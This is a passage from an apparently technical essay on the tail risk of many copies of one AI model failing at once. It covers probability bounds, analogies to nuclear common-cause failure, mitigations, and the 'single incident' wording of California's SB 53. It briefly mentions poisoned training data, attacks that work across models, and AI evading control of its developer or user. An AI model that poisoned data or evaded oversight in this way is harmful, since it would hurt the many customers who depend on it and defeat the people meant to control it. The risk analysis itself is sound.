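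Assuming a single peak is risky for copies of one model. The common-shock model has one peak near 9 failures and another at 1,000, so this assumption rules it out. A gradual cause such as a recession might justify a single peak for loans. For AI deployments, the assessor would need a reason to believe that faults affecting half the customers are less common than faults affecting a quarter of them.

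### Three deployments at a time

The 1,000 deployments can't all fail together more often than any three of them do. Rüschendorf gives the general rule that the chance of everything failing is at most the smallest known joint failure probability for any group. Data on triples can therefore distinguish models that are identical for pairs. In the running example, the chance that three given deployments fail together is 0.0062% in the beta model and 0.051% in the common-shock model.

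The pair-counting argument extends to groups of any size. Let tₖ be the probability that k given deployments all fail, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k deployments out of n. An average year has C(n, k) × tₖ failing groups of size k, and a year with m failures has C(m, k) of them. So

P(S ≥ m) ≤ tₖ × C(n, k) / C(m, k).

For k = 1 this is Markov's inequality, and for k = 2 it is the limit from counting pairs. If m = n, the right-hand side is tₖ. When deployments differ, the inequality still holds with tₖ averaged over all groups of size k.

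For at least 500 failures and k = 3, the ratio of the two counts is about 8. With the triple probability from the beta model, the limit is 0.050%. We can lower it further by also using q and ρ. A cubic curve then replaces the parabola above the step:

h(s) = s(s − x)² / [m(m − x)²].

The cubic touches the step at 0, x and m, and we choose x to minimize the cubic's average. For the beta model's triples, this gives x ≈ 54 and a limit of 0.028%. With other inputs, the best cubic may instead touch the step at x, m and n, as it does for the common shock in most rows below.

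| Harm events in a year | Only q and ρ | With beta-model triples | With common-shock triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 0.17% |
| At least 200 | 1.4% | 0.61% | 0.081% |
| At least 500 | 0.21% | 0.028% | 0.057% |
| All 1,000 | 0.051% | 0.0031% | 0.050% |
| Worst 99% VaR | 233 | 173 | 41 |

The common-shock model has the higher triple probability but the lower VaR. If two deployments have failed in this model, a given third has also failed about 85% of the time, compared with 10% in the beta model. Nearly all its joint failures must therefore come from rare events that affect almost every deployment. These events account for nearly all the correlation, so the total can vary only slightly in ordinary years, which keeps the VaR low.

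The models' predictions differ even more for larger groups. Ten given deployments all fail about once in 400 million years in the beta model, but still about once in 1,981 years in the common-shock model.

For equal deployments, the third moment of the total (the average of S³) gives the same information as the triple probability, once q and ρ are known. The fourth moment does the same for groups of four. Rüschendorf reports, in millions of euros, how further moments narrow the upper VaR limit for the European corporate loan portfolio discussed earlier.

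| Level | Variance | Also third moment | Also fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 615 | 563 | 561 |
| 99% | 1,245 | 941 | 835 |
| 99.5% | 1,709 | 1,178 | 990 |

The third moment lowers the limit by 8% at the 95% level and by 31% at the 99.5% level, so it is most useful for rare losses. But the rarity of these losses also makes the third moment hard to estimate. From a century of records without a shock, an assessor would estimate that three given deployments all fail about once in 1.2 million years, while the true figure in the common-shock model is once in 1,978 years. Using that estimate in the bound would give a much lower limit and a much larger error than using pairwise correlations.

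### Independent groups and known causes

Puccetti, Rüschendorf and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of Value-at-Risk bounds via independence and variance information*, find that knowing that some groups of losses are independent of each other strongly improves the bounds, even if the assessor knows nothing about dependence within the groups. A small variance can improve the bounds further.

An assessor may know that the deployments form 20 independent groups of 50, as in the earlier example, but not how deployments within a group are related. In the worst case, all 50 always fail together, as they did in that example. This gives a 99% ES of 105, so the 99% VaR can be at most 105. The limit is this low, even though the calculation doesn't use the correlation, because at least 500 failures would require the equivalent of ten independent groups to fail completely in the same year.

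An insurer or assessor needs a physical reason to treat groups of deployments as independent, not just zero correlation between them. Twenty industries that all use one model are not independent if the same update or attack can reach all of them.

Rüschendorf notes that information about positive dependence generally raises the lower bounds on risk but does little to reduce the upper ones. An assessor who learns that deployments tend to fail together therefore still can't rule out the worst case.

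With a partly known factor model, the assessor knows how a common cause changes the harm probability, but not how deployments fail together once that cause is fixed. For example, suppose the harm probability is 0.26% in 90% of years and 7.7% in the other 10%, perhaps depending on whether a certain kind of attack is circulating. The value of q alone limits the chance of at least 500 failures to 2%. On their own, the two rates don't lower this limit, because the failures in each type of year could still be concentrated in rare disasters.

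But the two rates account for 495 of the total variance of 504.4. If the assessor also knows that the overall correlation is 0.05, only 9.4 remains for everything else, and the limit falls to 0.005%. Knowing the factor helps because it explains the correlation, which leaves little variance for a further shock. An assessor who attributed the same correlation to the wrong cause would get an equally low limit, but it would be unjustified.

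### Common-cause failure in nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with backup equipment. A reactor may have four emergency pumps so that one failure does not matter, but a maintenance error or a design flaw can disable several at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

In the 1970s, Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which is unrelated to the beta distribution. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component in the group. If each pump fails with probability 1% and the share is 5%, all the pumps fail from a common cause with probability 0.05%. This is the same as the common-shock model, so for rare failures the beta factor is almost equal to the pairwise correlation.

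The beta-factor model needs only one parameter beyond the failure probability, which made it practical when data were scarce. But common causes often disable only two or three of four pumps. The model cannot represent these partial failures, and analysts who counted them as complete failures would overstate the chance of losing every pump.

The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed in 1987, instead records how many components fail in each event. For a group of four, α₁ is the share of failure events that involve one component, α₂ the share that involve two, and so on. Analysts can estimate these shares by counting events.

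Suppose a record for groups of four pumps contains 100 failure events. One pump failed in 90 of them, two in 6, three in 3 and all four in 1. That makes 90 + 12 + 9 + 4 = 115 pump failures, 25 of them in common-cause events. The beta factor is therefore 25/115, or 22%. If each pump has a failure probability of 1%, the chance of losing all four to a common cause is 0.22% under the beta-factor model.

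The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Only 4 of the 115 pump failures happened when all four pumps failed together, so the chance of losing all four together is 1% × 4/115, or 0.035%. The simpler model overstates this chance by a factor of more than six. It also assigns zero probability to a common cause disabling exactly two pumps, which matters if the reactor needs three.

A fleet of 1,000 AI deployments would need 1,000 alpha factors, which add up to 1, so any 999 of them determine the last. Nuclear analysts usually deal with small groups and can pool events from many plants over decades. For each event, they also ask what caused it, what allowed it to reach several components (such as a shared design or maintenance procedure), and whether it could happen at the plant under study.

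That engineering work may transfer better to AI than the formulas do. The blueprint reports that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very little data, and attributes this partly to site inspections and specialist engineers. For AI, it proposes a shared incident database that would record the model involved, the root cause and the affected organisations. An assessor could use these records to count how many customers each fault reached, instead of trying to infer this from pairwise correlations.

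### Limits on the reach of a shock

More detailed statistics cannot bring a valid upper bound below the true probability of a shock that makes every deployment fail. If an event with probability 0.05% makes all 1,000 deployments fail, the chance of at least m failures is at least 0.05% for every m up to 1,000. Knowing the joint failure probability of every group of 999 deployments would not lower the bound below 0.05% unless one of the inputs was wrong.

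To justify a lower limit, an assessor needs evidence about the event itself. In the leap-day example, a tester who sets the system's clock to 29 February can find in an hour a defect that decades of ordinary records would not reveal. The test would still miss defects that nobody thought to look for. The other option is to change the system so that a single event affects fewer deployments.

**Staged updates.** With a 0.5% yearly chance of a bad update, the earlier limit on the chance of at least 500 failures was 0.71%. If the provider first updates only 100 deployments and catches nine out of ten bad updates before updating the rest, the limit falls to about 0.26%, assuming the other 900 deployments then behave as in any other year. Staging doesn't help with a defect that is already in every copy.

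**Different models.** Suppose half the customers switch to a second model with the same yearly shock probability of 0.0505%. If the shocks are independent, the chance that all 1,000 deployments fail drops from one in 1,981 to about one in 4 million. But either of two shocks can now disable 500 deployments, so the chance of at least 500 failures doubles to about 0.10%.

The calculation also assumes that the two models fail independently, which using different providers does not guarantee. If one shock in five hits both models, all 1,000 deployments fail about once in 9,900 years, roughly 400 times as often as under independence. The blueprint lists several ways this could happen, including poisoned training data, attacks that work on all models and flaws in the protocols that connect agents to tools. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss. Different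 models may also run on the same cloud, since three companies supply about 60% of the cloud services the agent economy runs on.

According to the blueprint, most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready. This works well when a model goes offline, but less well when it keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because a system switches to its backup only after it detects a problem. The blueprint notes that agent failures are often silent in this way.

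A cap on each agent's spending limits total spending, however the agents' failures are related. If each of 1,000 agents needs human approval to spend more than $10,000, together they can't spend more than $10 million without it. This limit requires no estimate of q or ρ, but it covers only spending and depends on the approval system working. An insurer can also cap the total it pays for one event, but others then bear the excess.

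The blueprint also proposes circuit breakers, which would slow or isolate large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Existing safeguards mostly help single organisations manage their load and were not designed to stop harm from spreading across a network. Before assuming that a circuit breaker would reduce the size of a shock, an assessor would need to test whether it triggers early enough.

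### When do many harms count as one incident?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

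- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of the developer or user.

The Act does not define "single incident". If one attacker takes over a model and uses it to break into 1,000 companies in a coordinated operation, there is a strong case for calling this one incident. The case is weaker if a shared defect leads 1,000 copies to commit similar thefts independently over a year, since the victims, times and decisions differ.

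Insurers faced the same question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they disputed whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one occurrence or two, which affected how much they owed. Juries reached different answers for insurers with different policy wording. The blueprint suggests that AI policies should specify which shared features make several losses a single event. SB 53 has no such clause, so a court or regulator would have to decide.

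The choice of how to group failures into incidents can matter more than the correlation. Suppose each harm event in the running example seriously injures one person through conduct that the Act covers. If each deployment counts as a separate incident, no incident can pass the threshold of 50, even if all 1,000 deployments fail. If all failures with a shared cause count as one incident, an incident can pass the threshold only if there are at least 51 failures in a year. The sharp upper bound on the probability of that many failures is 19.4%, while the probability under the common-shock model is about 0.05%.

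If each harm event causes $5 million in property damage, a total above $1 billion in a year requires at least 201 failures. The chance of that many is at most 1.4%. The same limit applies to the chance that a single incident costs more than $1 billion, because the year's total includes every incident.

Even so, the bound can't determine whether a developer faces a catastrophic risk under the Act, because SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no probability threshold. The Act's definition also leaves out many harms that could affect every customer at once. For instance, a faulty update that made a model give dangerous medical advice would probably not meet the definition, however many people it injured, unless it also involved one of the three kinds of conduct.

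### Claims for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The next table applies the pairwise bound to claims that a safety case for the running example might include. Every claim in the first column depends on q being 1% and ρ being 0.05 for the coming year.

| Claims that the bound can support | Claims that it cannot support |
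|---|---|
| The chance of at least 500 failures is at most 0.21%. | At least 500 failures will occur about once in 480 years. |
| A reserve for 233 failures is enough in at least 99% of years. | The reserve will still be enough after an update or an attack changes q or ρ. |
| A model of the fleet that gives a 99% VaR of 300 is inconsistent with the inputs. | A model that gives a 99% VaR of 111 is correct because it matches the inputs. |
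| A shock that disables every deployment has a yearly chance of at most 0.051%. | Low correlation in tests or past records shows that no such shock exists. |
| At $5 million per failure, the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1.4%. | The system poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53. |
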